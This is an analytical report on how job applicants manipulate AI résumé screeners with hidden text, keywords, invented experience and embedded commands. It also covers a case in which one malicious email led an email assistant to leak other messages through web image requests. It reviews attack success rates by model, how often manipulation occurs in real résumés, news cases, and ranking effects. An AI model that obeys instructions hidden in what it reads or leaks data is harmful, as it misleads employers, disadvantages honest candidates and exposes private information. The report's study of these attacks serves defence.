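Zhao and Wei's scale, which runs from observing to carrying out actions, covers only part of this risk, because the risk also depends on what data the agent can read. An agent that sends messages without approval but sees one public profile at a time can embarrass the employer but has little to leak. An agent that only drafts messages for approval but reads the whole database could still put another candidate's details into a draft, and the employer then depends on the recruiter to notice the mistake.

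An employer reviewing its recruiting agent's list of tools could also easily miss a permission that lets data out, such as permission to display images from the web. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw in an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary of recent mail. One malicious email made the assistant pass the contents of dozens of others to an outsider's online form. The assistant didn't need to send an email to do this, because it could display web images, and requesting an image can carry text to the site that hosts it. The company fixed the flaw.

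Lawyers who advise employers have started to recommend tighter limits on these tools. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* recommends giving AI tools only the access they need and requiring confirmation before any sensitive action. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) says AI should not reject applicants, send sensitive communications or alter records by itself. This advice is sensible, but it removes some of the automation that vendors are selling. An agent that must wait for approval can't answer a candidate at midnight, and an employer with hundreds of candidates may decide to tolerate an occasional strange email.

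## How often does manipulation succeed in tests?

In tests, manipulation has improved the result for anywhere from 7% of candidates to nearly all of them. The rate depends mostly on which model does the screening, how much it reasons before it answers and what the candidate adds. Mu and colleagues varied all three in December 2025 and reported the most detailed figures.

### Twelve screeners and sixteen manipulations

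Mu and colleagues collected 1,000 job postings and 1,000 profiles from LinkedIn, covering 14 fields of work. To imitate how people choose where to apply, they matched each profile with its five most similar postings and discarded any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5. They then drew 150 of the remaining pairs at random. Most of the candidates were therefore plausible applicants, so the results don't depend on obvious mismatches.

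Each model rated the honest profiles, replying with only the level and no reasons, and then rated them again with an instruction, concealed keywords, invented experience or rewritten job requirements added. Each type went into four places in turn, which makes sixteen manipulated versions. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and most were small or inexpensive. Three of them ran at two levels of reasoning, so there were twelve configurations in all. These are the attack success rates without any defence, in percent, averaged over the four places:

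| Model | Concealed keywords | Instruction | Invented experience | Rewritten requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6 | 12.6 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1 | 20.6 | 16.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7 | 92.3 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4 | 82.6 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B, high reasoning | 7.3 | 11.9 | 28.7 | 66.2 |
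| GPT OSS 120B, low reasoning | 8.5 | 16.2 | 21.3 | 74.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5 | 39.0 | 28.9 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3 | 8.1 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 17.9 | 26.8 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.5 | 29.9 | 38.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 14.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 22.5 | 32.5 | 46.2 | 81.2 |

GPT-4o mini shows the sharpest contrast between types of manipulation. Rewritten requirements raised the ratings of 97.5% of candidates, while concealed keywords raised the ratings of only 6.6%. The order is similar for most of the other models. Without the two GPT-5 configurations with minimal reasoning, the averages are about 12% for keywords, 21% for instructions, 30% for invented experience and 61% for rewritten requirements.

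The 97.5% figure may be partly due to the amount of text. The instruction was one sentence, while the false requirements were about ten separate notices, some of which also included instructions on what rating to give. On GPT-4o mini, the single instruction worked for 12.6% of candidates, so the presence of an instruction can't explain the 97.5% by itself. Repetition might explain some of it, but nobody has tested a short version of the false requirements against an equally short instruction.

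The rates also have an upper limit, because a candidate who already has the top rating can't be upgraded. The limit is lower for models that give honest candidates the top rating more often. In a separate comparison, the DeepSeek model rated 34.1% of honest candidates a strong match and Gemini 1.3%. If the 150 tested pairs were similar, about 66% of candidates could have risen with DeepSeek and almost all of them with Gemini. Rewritten requirements had similar success rates on the two models, 52.9% for DeepSeek and 50.8% for Gemini, but on that assumption DeepSeek upgraded roughly four-fifths of the candidates it could have upgraded and Gemini about half. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the limit was about 81%, so the false requirements seem to have worked for nearly every candidate who could be upgraded.

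Small differences in the table mean little because, with 150 pairs, a single rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded about 95% of the time on average with minimal reasoning and about 20% with high reasoning. No other change Mu and colleagues made to a model's settings had as large an effect. Reasoning may give a model a chance to compare the hidden claims with the rest of the profile and detect a mismatch.

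Reasoning helped other models much less. It lowered the average success rate of manipulation from about 46% to 35% for Qwen3, and only from 30% to 29% for GPT OSS 120B. For GPT OSS, more reasoning made invented experience more effective, raising its success rate from 21.3% to 28.7%, perhaps because a model that examines a false job closely finds more reasons to favor the candidate. The DeepSeek model, a version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model, also did worse than the ordinary Llama model on every type of manipulation, although the two differ in more than their reasoning.

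It is also unclear whether reasoning was the only thing that changed. Mu and colleagues say the high setting used more advanced prompting, but they say elsewhere that all the models shared one evaluation prompt. An employer could reasonably turn reasoning up, which costs more per candidate, but should test the effect on its own screener.

On GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, concealed keywords worked for 93.7% of candidates, about as often as the other types did, although they barely affected most models. Where the text appeared also made almost no difference. Perhaps nearly any addition to the profile would have raised the rating. A test with harmless text of the same length would help settle this, but Mu and colleagues report none.

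They were also surprised that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning averaged about 91%, while the older GPT-4o mini averaged 39%. They suggest that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to avoid harmful outputs, and that this didn't teach them to resist calling someone a strong match, because doing so is harmless. They didn't test this idea, and it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini presumably had the same training at both reasoning levels and resisted fairly well at one of them.

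### Which place in the résumé works best?

Mu and colleagues contradict themselves about where manipulative text works best. In their discussion and conclusion, they write that text at the end of the résumé is consistently the most effective, perhaps because models give more weight to what they read last. But they write in the results section that the most vulnerable place for most models is the metadata, meaning profile fields such as name, current position and location.

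The main results table supports the second statement, though not strongly. The profile fields had the highest success rate in six of the twelve configurations, the end of the résumé in four and the beginning of the "About" section in two. The average rates across all twelve were about 45% for the fields, 42% for both the end of the résumé and the beginning of "About", and 36% for the end of "About". The end of the résumé is clearly ahead only in a separate table, from tests of defences that apparently used a single model, where its rate was 52% against 43% for the fields.

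Success rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o mini, text at the end succeeded 50.5% of the time and text at the beginning of "About" 36.8%. With Gemini, the order was reversed, at 13.7% and 30.7%, so a general tendency to favour the last thing read can't explain both results. An employer would miss much of the problem by inspecting only the end of each résumé, or by assuming that a "location" field could contain only a location.

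### Candidates whom people would reject

A higher rating may still be correct, so Mu and colleagues used the 61 pairs that their three human raters had labelled to test whether manipulation promotes plainly unsuitable people. All three raters agreed on 20 of the pairs, and they labelled 19 of those "no match".

Without manipulation, the models also gave "no match" 94.7% of the time on this subset. With manipulation, they rated the candidate a potential or strong match 42.2% of the time, averaged over all models, types and places. Mu and colleagues report this figure as the attack success rate, but 5.3% had such a rating without manipulation, so the increase due to manipulation is about 37 percentage points.

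This is the best evidence that hidden text can get an unsuitable person through a screener, because it doesn't rely on the model's initial assessment. But it comes from about 19 pairs, so a single candidate accounts for more than five percentage points. The average also includes the two GPT-5 configurations that upgraded almost everybody. Across all 150 pairs, the average success rate was 41%, almost the same as on this subset. If this small subset is representative, being clearly unqualified made a candidate's cheating little or no less likely to succeed.

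### Disagreement without any manipulation

Screeners often disagree about honest candidates too. Mu and colleagues gave 463 pairs, with nothing added to the profiles, to the DeepSeek model, Gemini and Qwen3 without reasoning. All three gave the same match level for only 96 pairs, or 20.7%. For another 48 pairs, each model chose a different level. One candidate for a job leading software teams had done similar work and held two relevant certificates. DeepSeek rated this person a strong match, Gemini a potential match and Qwen3 no match.

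Some agreement happens by chance, so Mu and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two raters agree on average, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often the raters use each level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Based on the published figures, any two of the three models agreed on about 43.7% of pairs and would have agreed on about 38.9% by chance. That gives a kappa of (0.437 − 0.389) / (1 − 0.389), or about 0.08. Once you know how strict each model is in general, its rating of a particular candidate does very little to predict another model's rating.

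The human raters did only slightly better, with a kappa of 0.12 for the three levels. When Mu and colleagues merged potential and strong matches into a single "match" category, the three raters still agreed on only 25 of the 61 pairs, for a kappa of 0.17. The raters' experience was in software and machine-learning jobs, while the postings came from many fields, which may have lowered agreement.

This disagreement makes the attack success rates harder to interpret. DeepSeek rated 80.3% of the honest candidates as at least a potential match, while Gemini rated 19.9% that way. If Joan Pettit hides a sentence in her résumé and Gemini moves her from no match to potential match, the attack has succeeded, but DeepSeek might well have given her that rating for the honest résumé. The choice of model can affect her rating more than most kinds of hidden text. A test on one model is also a poor guide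 to another, so an employer that replaces the model behind its screener needs to test the screener again.

Disagreement doesn't excuse the manipulation, because a strict screener at least applies the same standard to every applicant, while hidden text helps only the applicant who added it.

### Models released in 2026

The newest models Mu and colleagues tested date from 2025, and AI companies have since trained their models harder against prompt injection. There is little evidence on how newer models handle résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that three of four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, often obeyed commands in synthetic résumés when the prompt had no protection. Barach reported a 100% success rate against an unprotected screener, but the screener was a program written to imitate an obedient model, so the rate reflects how the simulation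 was designed.

The companies' own reports, called system cards, give much lower success rates for general prompt injection. The main outside test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from the security firm Gray Swan, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads while writing code, using tools or operating a computer. An attack succeeds if the agent then does something harmful, such as stealing data or making an unauthorized payment. With up to 15 attempts at each scenario, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, and no successes in 129 web browser scenarios. The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank their models.

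An applicant usually sends one résumé per vacancy and never sees the score, so the relevant figure for an applicant is the success rate of a single attempt. For GPT-6 Astra, that rate must be between 0.6% (8.5% divided by 15) and 8.5%. A large employer, however, may receive hundreds of manipulated résumés and needs the screener to resist all of them.

Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat compared figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th, so the attacks probably failed throughout in some scenarios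 and succeeded early in others. An employer can't tell from either rate which kind of scenario its own screener resembles.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom worked when typed directly into a chat, but worked more often when they arrived through tools or outside content. A résumé also reaches the model as outside content.

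The general tests are most relevant to recruiting agents that can take actions. A résumé containing an instruction to email other candidates' details to a stranger is similar to the attacks Gray Swan tests, and the improvement since 2025 probably makes that attack harder.

These tests are much less relevant to candidates' scores. A model can learn that sending private data to a stranger is suspicious, whoever asks for it, but "strong match" is one of the answers the employer requested and doesn't look harmful. The tests also look for obedience to instructions, but most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés contains no explicit instruction. In ten of the twelve configurations that Mu and colleagues tested, invented experience worked more often than the instruction did. Better resistance to commands would do little to stop manipulation that doesn't use them.

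An employer may not be using the newest model. Screening every applicant with a large reasoning model is expensive, and an employer who buys a finished product may not know which model it contains or how much reasoning the vendor lets it do.

### From the laboratory to an employer's system

None of these researchers measured success on an employer's live system. Mu and colleagues took the model's one-word rating as the result. In practice, text extraction or parsing might remove the hidden text before the model reads it, and a candidate with a higher rating may still rank too low for a recruiter to see.

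These differences suggest that laboratory tests overstate how often manipulation would succeed at many employers. Mu and colleagues also found that adding one warning sentence to the prompt lowered most of the success rates, and an employer may already have something similar. Testing one candidate at a time also doesn't show the effect of competition, which Baxi and colleagues found when many candidates used the same trick.

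Other differences suggest that the tests may underestimate how often manipulation would succeed. Mu and colleagues generated their hidden text from templates, with stock company names and lists of keywords, but a determined applicant could write something more convincing for a particular job. They also tested each type of manipulation separately, whereas a real applicant can combine several. A test with three broad levels can also miss a small gain in rank that leads to an interview.

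Public incidents such as the flan recipe can't show how often manipulation succeeds, but vendors and employers could measure this because they have both the résumés and the decisions made on them.

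## How many applicants do it?

About 1% of résumés contain hidden text that seems meant to sway screening software, according to the largest count so far, and roughly one in 1,400 contains a hidden command. Yet in surveys, about 40% of job seekers say they have used hidden text. The counts are better evidence because they come from the résumés themselves, though only a few companies have supplied them.

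### The count at hireEZ

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés in two datasets, and their detector flagged 2,030. It flagged 993 of the 83,277 résumés (1.19%) in the matching dataset, which was sampled from hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. It flagged 1,037 of the 113,405 résumés (0.91%) in the ATS dataset, which came from several applicant tracking systems and is dated July 2019 to December 2025.

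About 1% seems a fair estimate of the overall rate. Zhang and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because the detector may have missed some hidden text, but calling them that is a little too confident, since they also estimate that about one in seven flagged résumés was a false alarm. Removing the false alarms would lower the overall rate from 1.03% to about 0.9%, and adding any missed cases would raise it again.

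Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, said that some applicants may have used templates that already contained the hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University). The figures also count résumés rather than people. hireEZ removed the names before the analysis, so an applicant who sent the same altered résumé to ten employers could be counted more than once.

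### A rise in 2024, then a fall

In the ATS dataset, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching dataset starts near the peak, and its rate fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. If the ATS résumés are spread evenly over time, there are about 8,700 per half-year, and a fall from 1.2% to 0.67% is too large to be chance.

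The ATS rate was higher in 2024 than in earlier years, but by late 2025 it was back in its old range. Zhang and colleagues mention only the rise in their abstract, where they write that prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years".

Kingery goes further, saying that the trend is "accelerating quickly" and that numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The matching dataset has the same dates, and Zhang and colleagues estimated its monthly numbers by multiplying the flagged rate by the total number of résumés. If the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% while the number of flagged résumés rose sevenfold, the total must have grown about tenfold (7 × 1.5 / 1.0 = 10.5). This estimate is rough because the monthly rate moved between 0.8% and 1.6%, but the increase seems to come from hireEZ handling many more résumés. That means more work for whoever checks them,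 but it doesn't show that a typical applicant became more likely to hide text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants grew more cautious once employers began looking for it. They didn't test either idea. Publicity about prompt injection doesn't fit the data well, because most of the flagged résumés contain no command. Publicity about hidden keywords may explain more. Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (August 2023) described a Washington Post report about applicants who copied keywords, or the whole job description, into their résumés in white. Fortune (2024) later described job seekers as desperate, with US unemployment at 4.1%, up from 3.8% in October 2023. The rate could also have changed because the dataset included a different mix of employers over time.

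### Many keywords, few commands

Data injection, which contains no command, accounts for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching dataset and 95.7% in the ATS dataset. Lists of skills are the most common kind. The remaining flagged résumés, about 94 in the matching dataset and 45 in the ATS dataset, contain commands. These roughly 140 résumés are 0.07% of the total. Kingery's article describes all the flagged résumés, 1% of the total, as having hidden instructions, which overstates the number with commands more than tenfold.

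Commands appear in about one in 880 résumés in the newer matching dataset and one in 2,500 in the ATS dataset. Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible sign of growth. Some difference is to be expected, because more than three years of the ATS data come from before ChatGPT, when almost no software would have followed a command in a résumé. The two datasets also cover different applicants, so comparing them can't show whether commands are spreading.

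Hiding keywords in résumés is much older. ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, described a human-resources director who thought her applicant-tracking system was broken because the same five applicants came up first whatever she searched for. She pasted one of their résumés into Word, turned all the text black and found keywords between the paragraphs. Two other recruiters then found the same thing in their own files. The article is undated but mentions that airports have tightened passenger security, so it probably dates from soon after 2001.

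The job site Indeed has made the only other published measurement of commands in real résumés comparable to the one at hireEZ. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) describe a monitoring system that samples 5% of each day's uploaded résumés and uses an LLM to look for commands. They estimate that at least about 0.01% of résumés, or one in 10,000, contain them. They also assembled a test set in which 168 of 1,945 real résumés (8.6%) contain commands, but that percentage isn't an estimate of how common commands are, because they deliberately collected extra résumés with commands.

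Indeed's figure is about a seventh of hireEZ's. Augey and colleagues' detector works only on résumés in English, and Indeed probably receives applications for a wider range of jobs. The two companies may also differ in what they count as a command rather than a boast, and nobody has run both detectors on the same files. Even the lower rate means about 100 commands in every million résumés, and Augey and colleagues describe a platform that processes millions a day.

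Most of these applicants seem to copy their commands. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) found that the commands in Indeed's résumés were often phrases that circulate widely online. In every case they identified, the applicant used very small white type.

### Differences between groups

Rates vary somewhat with experience and education. In the matching dataset, people with 15 to 20 years of experience have the highest rate, 1.40%, but that is only 48 résumés. The rate is about 0.8% for people with more than 20 years. In the ATS dataset, rates vary less with experience, from 0.76% to 1.08%. People with master's degrees have slightly higher rates than people with bachelor's degrees in both datasets (1.26% against 1.07%, and 1.14% against 0.95%). PhD holders have the lowest rates, just under 0.6%, but these come from seven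 résumés in one dataset and five in the other.

Applicants with entry-level or executive job titles have above-average rates of manipulation, and managers have the lowest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to competition early in a career and high stakes near the top. But applicants with less than two years of experience have roughly average rates, which is hard to reconcile with the early-career explanation.

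In the matching dataset, the rate of flagged résumés is 1.29% for Asia, 1.23% for Europe and 1.01% for North America. Technology has the most flagged résumés of any industry, 279 in the matching dataset and 180 in the ATS dataset, mainly because so many of the applicants work in it. Its rates, 1.26% and 1.04%, are close to average. Marketing and project management have higher rates in both datasets. Real estate and entertainment appear to have even higher rates, but they have 13 or fewer cases.

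False alarms could explain some of these differences. If a template popular in one country or trade leaves stray hidden text in files, applicants there will look less honest than they are.

Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use the figures to prejudge individual applicants, and say the legitimate use is to decide where to focus detection. Even among applicants with 15 to 20 years of experience, the detector flagged only 1.40%, or about one in 70, so an employer who distrusted everyone in that group would be wrong about nearly all of them.

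### Applicants in the news

News stories give a different impression because they are mostly about commands. In September 2026, People Matters relayed a Business Insider report about Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption. In an application for a legal and compliance job, he found about 1,500 characters of white text telling any AI system to rate the applicant as highly qualified.

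The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes several more cases. One applicant to the staffing firm ManpowerGroup hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot. A recruiter in Britain found a hidden command when he turned a résumé's text black. The applicant, a 23-year-old who had got the idea from TikTok, didn't get the job. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of adding a hidden command, but at least one recruiter rejected him after discovering it.

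In the most striking account, a recent graduate applied for about 60 psychology jobs with her ordinary résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden praise and commands written by ChatGPT, applied for about 30 more jobs, and got six interviews and a job. If the hidden text had no effect, an applicant with those totals would see a split this uneven about once in 200 times. But newspapers look for stories like hers, and if 2,000 people with similar records had tried hidden text that did nothing, about ten would have had a jump that large by luck. She may also have changed other things between the two rounds, such as the kind of employer she applied to. The Ohio Employer Law Blog describes a similar post by an applicant who said he had an interview within a day and two more scheduled that week, but its answer to whether the hidden text was the cause is "Who knows."

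These accounts show that some applicants hide commands and that some recruiters find them. They can't show how common the practice is, because an applicant whose hidden text went unnoticed and brought no interviews has little to tell a reporter.

### Where the 41% comes from

The most widely reported survey figure comes from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a press release from a maker of hiring software. Of 1,200 job seekers in the United States, 41% admitted to using prompt injections, which Greenhouse describes as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters. Of those who hadn't used them, 52% said they were considering it. Paoli's *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (2025) adds that use was highest in IT, at 65%, and in banking or finance, at 54%. In hireEZ's résumés, by contrast, the rate for technology is close to the average.

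FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing* reports that 42% of candidates in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Germany said they had used prompt injections. The figure comes from Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) and is almost certainly from another part of the 2025 survey, not a second survey. The 2026 report covers 1,700 job seekers, 198 recruiters and 373 hiring managers. The 2025 survey covered 2,900 job seekers in the same three countries and the United States, 1,200 of them American, and 1,236 recruiters and hiring managers, 665 of them American. Leaving out the Americans gives 1,700 job seekers and 571 recruiters and hiring managers, the same totals as in the 2026 report.

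Greenhouse can also check actual résumés, since it processes some 300 million applications a year. It estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star. Its figure from asking people that same year was 41%.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text that looks like manipulation | About 1% |
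| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden commands | About 0.07% |
| Augey and colleagues | Résumés with commands | At least about 0.01% |
| Greenhouse, in The Star | Résumés with "a trick" | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | Résumés with hidden text, among those it scans with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |
| Greenhouse | US hiring managers who say they have caught hidden prompts | 22% |

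Part of the gap arises because one person sends many résumés. Someone who tried hidden text once can truthfully answer yes in a survey, even if none of their other applications had any. But if people who hide text send as many applications as everyone else, the 41% who answered yes would account for hidden text in 1% of résumés only if they used it in about one application in 41. The psychology graduate used it in about 30 out of 90. If everyone who answered yes used it at that rate, about 14% of résumés would contain hidden text.

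Missed cases can't explain the gap either. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 résumés that their detectors had passed as clean and found no manipulation. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of such résumés could still contain some, which would put the true rate near 4%, well below 14%.

The most likely explanation for the rest is that many respondents understood the question more broadly than Greenhouse intended. "Prompt injection" is an unfamiliar term, and someone who had asked ChatGPT to work the advertisement's keywords into a résumé might well say yes. In the same survey, 36% said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, a figure that is more plausible if it includes people who only blurred their background. Greenhouse's note on its methods gives the sample sizes but not the wording of the question or how it recruited respondents. Greenhouse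 also sells hiring software, which a high figure helps to promote.

The finding that 22% of hiring managers had caught hidden prompts is easier to reconcile with the counts. If 1% of résumés contain a trick, a manager who reads 25 résumés and notices every trick has a 22% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22). If the managers meant only commands, which appear in one résumé in 1,400, each would have had to read about 350 résumés to have the same chance, which is still plausible for someone who hires often.

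ManpowerGroup's figure is harder to explain. The company's head of data analytics said that it detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year. That count may include innocent hidden text, which Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude, but this explains little of the difference between 1% and 10%, because only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés had any text that looked suspicious on the first, purely visual check. Other possible explanations are that ManpowerGroup uses AI mainly on applications for certain kinds of jobs, or that its software treats small or pale type as hidden when hireEZ's would not.

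## Who gains and who loses when candidates write for the machine?

When a hidden sentence lifts one candidate three places in a ranking, the other candidates lose three places between them. In the most detailed test of this effect, less experienced candidates had the most to gain. Candidates who openly let an AI tool write their résumés may also get ahead of people who write their own, and far more applicants use AI this way than hide text.

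### Ten candidates for one job

Baxi and colleagues invented ten résumés from a single template for an advertised IT support job in the New York area that asked for at least five years' experience. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the ten candidates without ties, then ranked them again after one candidate had added either the sentence of praise or a command to rate that candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained. The researchers ran each test 100 times and shuffled the résumés each time.

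In one group, all ten candidates had five years' experience. A mixed group had five candidates with ten years and five with five years, so even the "weaker" candidates met the advertised minimum. These are the average gains in places, next to the largest average gain that the ranking allows:

| Who added the text | Largest possible | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, command | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, command |
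| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.5 | 4.16 | 4.09 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| A stronger candidate in the mixed group | 2 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| A weaker candidate in the mixed group | 7 | 3.04 | 6.50 | −0.04 | 2.64 |

How many places a candidate can gain depends on where they start. Ten equal candidates have an average place of 5.5, so one who always jumps to first gains 4.5 places on average. In the mixed group, if the stronger candidates hold the top five places, they start third on average and can gain an average of only two places, while the weaker candidates start eighth on average and can gain seven.

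On DeepSeek, the command moved almost any candidate to the top. Weaker candidates rose an average of 6.50 places out of a possible seven, to an average rank of about 1.5. They also rose in more rounds than stronger candidates did (93.2% against 79.0%), but one in five of the stronger candidates was already first and could not rise, so the most that group could have reached was 80%.

Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. This fairly describes the effect of praise but understates the effect of the command on DeepSeek, where a weaker candidate must have passed all five stronger ones in most rounds. Baxi and colleagues also write that manipulation is weaker on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for three of the four combinations of model and text. The exception is the command on DeepSeek, where the average gain was 4.23 places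 in the mixed group and 4.09 among equal candidates.

Two of the figures for GPT-4o mini look odd together. Praise raised an equal candidate by 0.64 places on average, but only 7.4% of candidates rose at all. Nobody can rise more than nine places, and 7.4% of nine is 0.67, so nearly every candidate who rose would have to jump from last place to first. This is possible, but a mistake in one of the two figures seems more likely.

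The average loss to the other candidates looks small. When one of ten equal candidates gains 4.16 places, the other nine lose an average of 0.46 each. But in practice the loss isn't spread evenly. Suppose the hospital group interviews the top five people for its payroll job, with Derek Oyelaran ranked fifth and Joan Pettit eighth. If a hidden command moves Joan to first, the top four each drop a place but still get interviews, while Derek drops to sixth and doesn't get one.

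These results come from one job and one résumé template, and the candidates differed in quality only by years of experience. Real candidates differ in many more ways, which could make a single sentence matter less. But DeepSeek's response to the command suggests that such differences are unreliable protection, since a five-year gap in experience barely reduced the weaker candidates' success.

### What happens when more candidates do it?

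Baxi and colleagues then gave the same text to more of the ten equal candidates and ran each combination 30 times. On DeepSeek, the average gain fell steadily as more candidates used it, and the share who rose approached zero once about eight of the ten had it. They conclude that competition removes the advantage and screening becomes more resilient as manipulation spreads.

The arithmetic of ranks accounts for part of this collapse. Suppose k of N equal candidates add the text, and the model obeys perfectly by giving them the top k places. Their average place was (N + 1)/2 and is now (k + 1)/2, so their average gain is

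(N + 1)/2 − (k + 1)/2 = (N − k)/2

The places they gain must come from the N − k candidates who added nothing, and each of those loses k/2 places on average. For ten candidates:

| Candidates who add the text | Average gain for each of them | Average loss for each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | no others left |

The average gain falls to zero even though the model in this calculation is as easy to fool at the bottom of the table as at the top, so a falling gain is poor evidence that the model resists manipulation. As the gain falls, honest candidates lose more, and the last one left drops from the middle of the list to the bottom.

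The incentive to add the text doesn't weaken as more candidates add it. If k of the other N − 1 candidates have added it, an honest candidate's expected rank is (N + k + 1)/2. Adding it too improves that rank to (k + 2)/2, a gain of (N − 1)/2 places, or 4.5 places when there are ten candidates. Baxi and colleagues measure every gain against a ranking in which nobody cheats, so their results don't show this incentive. The situation has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, because each candidate does better by adding the text but nobody benefits if everyone adds it.

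The share of candidates who rose is better evidence that DeepSeek's behaviour changed. If the model had put eight manipulators in the top eight places and kept them in their original order, about two-thirds of them would have risen, because each would have passed any honest candidate who started ahead. The reported share was close to zero, so DeepSeek must have largely stopped rewarding the text by then, and the honest candidates probably lost less than the table suggests.

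Employers are far from that situation. If about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, as Zhang and colleagues' count at hireEZ suggests, a vacancy with 100 applicants will get about one such résumé, which is close to the condition in which the text worked best.

### Who can afford to adapt?

Strategic classification is the branch of machine-learning theory that deals with people who change what a decision system sees in order to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects. Contestant has true characteristics x but can present y instead, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximizes

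f(y) − c(x, y)

Jury wants decisions that are right for the original x, the data as it was before anyone changed it to get a better result. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, so it chooses pupils by the number of books at home, and parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as behaviour that is neither dishonest nor against the rules, which fits a padded résumé better than an invented job, but the mathematics is the same for both.

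An employer can respond to padding by raising the bar. Suppose a screener scores payroll candidates out of 100, people whose honest score is at least 60 can do the job, and candidates want an interview enough to add up to 15 points by padding. With the bar at 60, everyone whose honest score is at least 45 gets an interview. If the employer raises the bar to 75, only people whose honest score is at least 60 can reach it, so the employer makes no mistakes. But a capable person with an honest score of 60 now has to add 15 points of padding to get an interview, and one who refuses to pad doesn't get one.

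Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average of the lowest cost at which each qualified person could get accepted:

B(f) = E[minimum cost of reaching acceptance | qualified]

Milli and colleagues proved, for a broad class of cost functions, that when an institution raises its bar to stay accurate against gaming, it also increases the burden on qualified applicants. They argue that an institution should often set its bar between the one that suits honest applicants and the one that is most accurate against strategic applicants. Earlier work had mostly considered only the institution's gains.

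The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to adapt. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied two groups, one of which finds it harder to raise its scores. In the payroll example, suppose candidates with a career coach can add 15 points, while the same effort adds only five for those without one. The right bar would be 75 for the first group and 65 for the second, but the employer can't tell the groups apart and must set one bar for everyone. At 70, it accepts coached candidates with honest scores of 55 to 59, who can't do the job, and rejects uncoached candidates with scores of 60 to 64, who can. Hu and colleagues proved that wrongly accepted candidates always come from the group that adapts more easily and wrongly rejected ones from the other, so moving the bar changes only how many there are of each.

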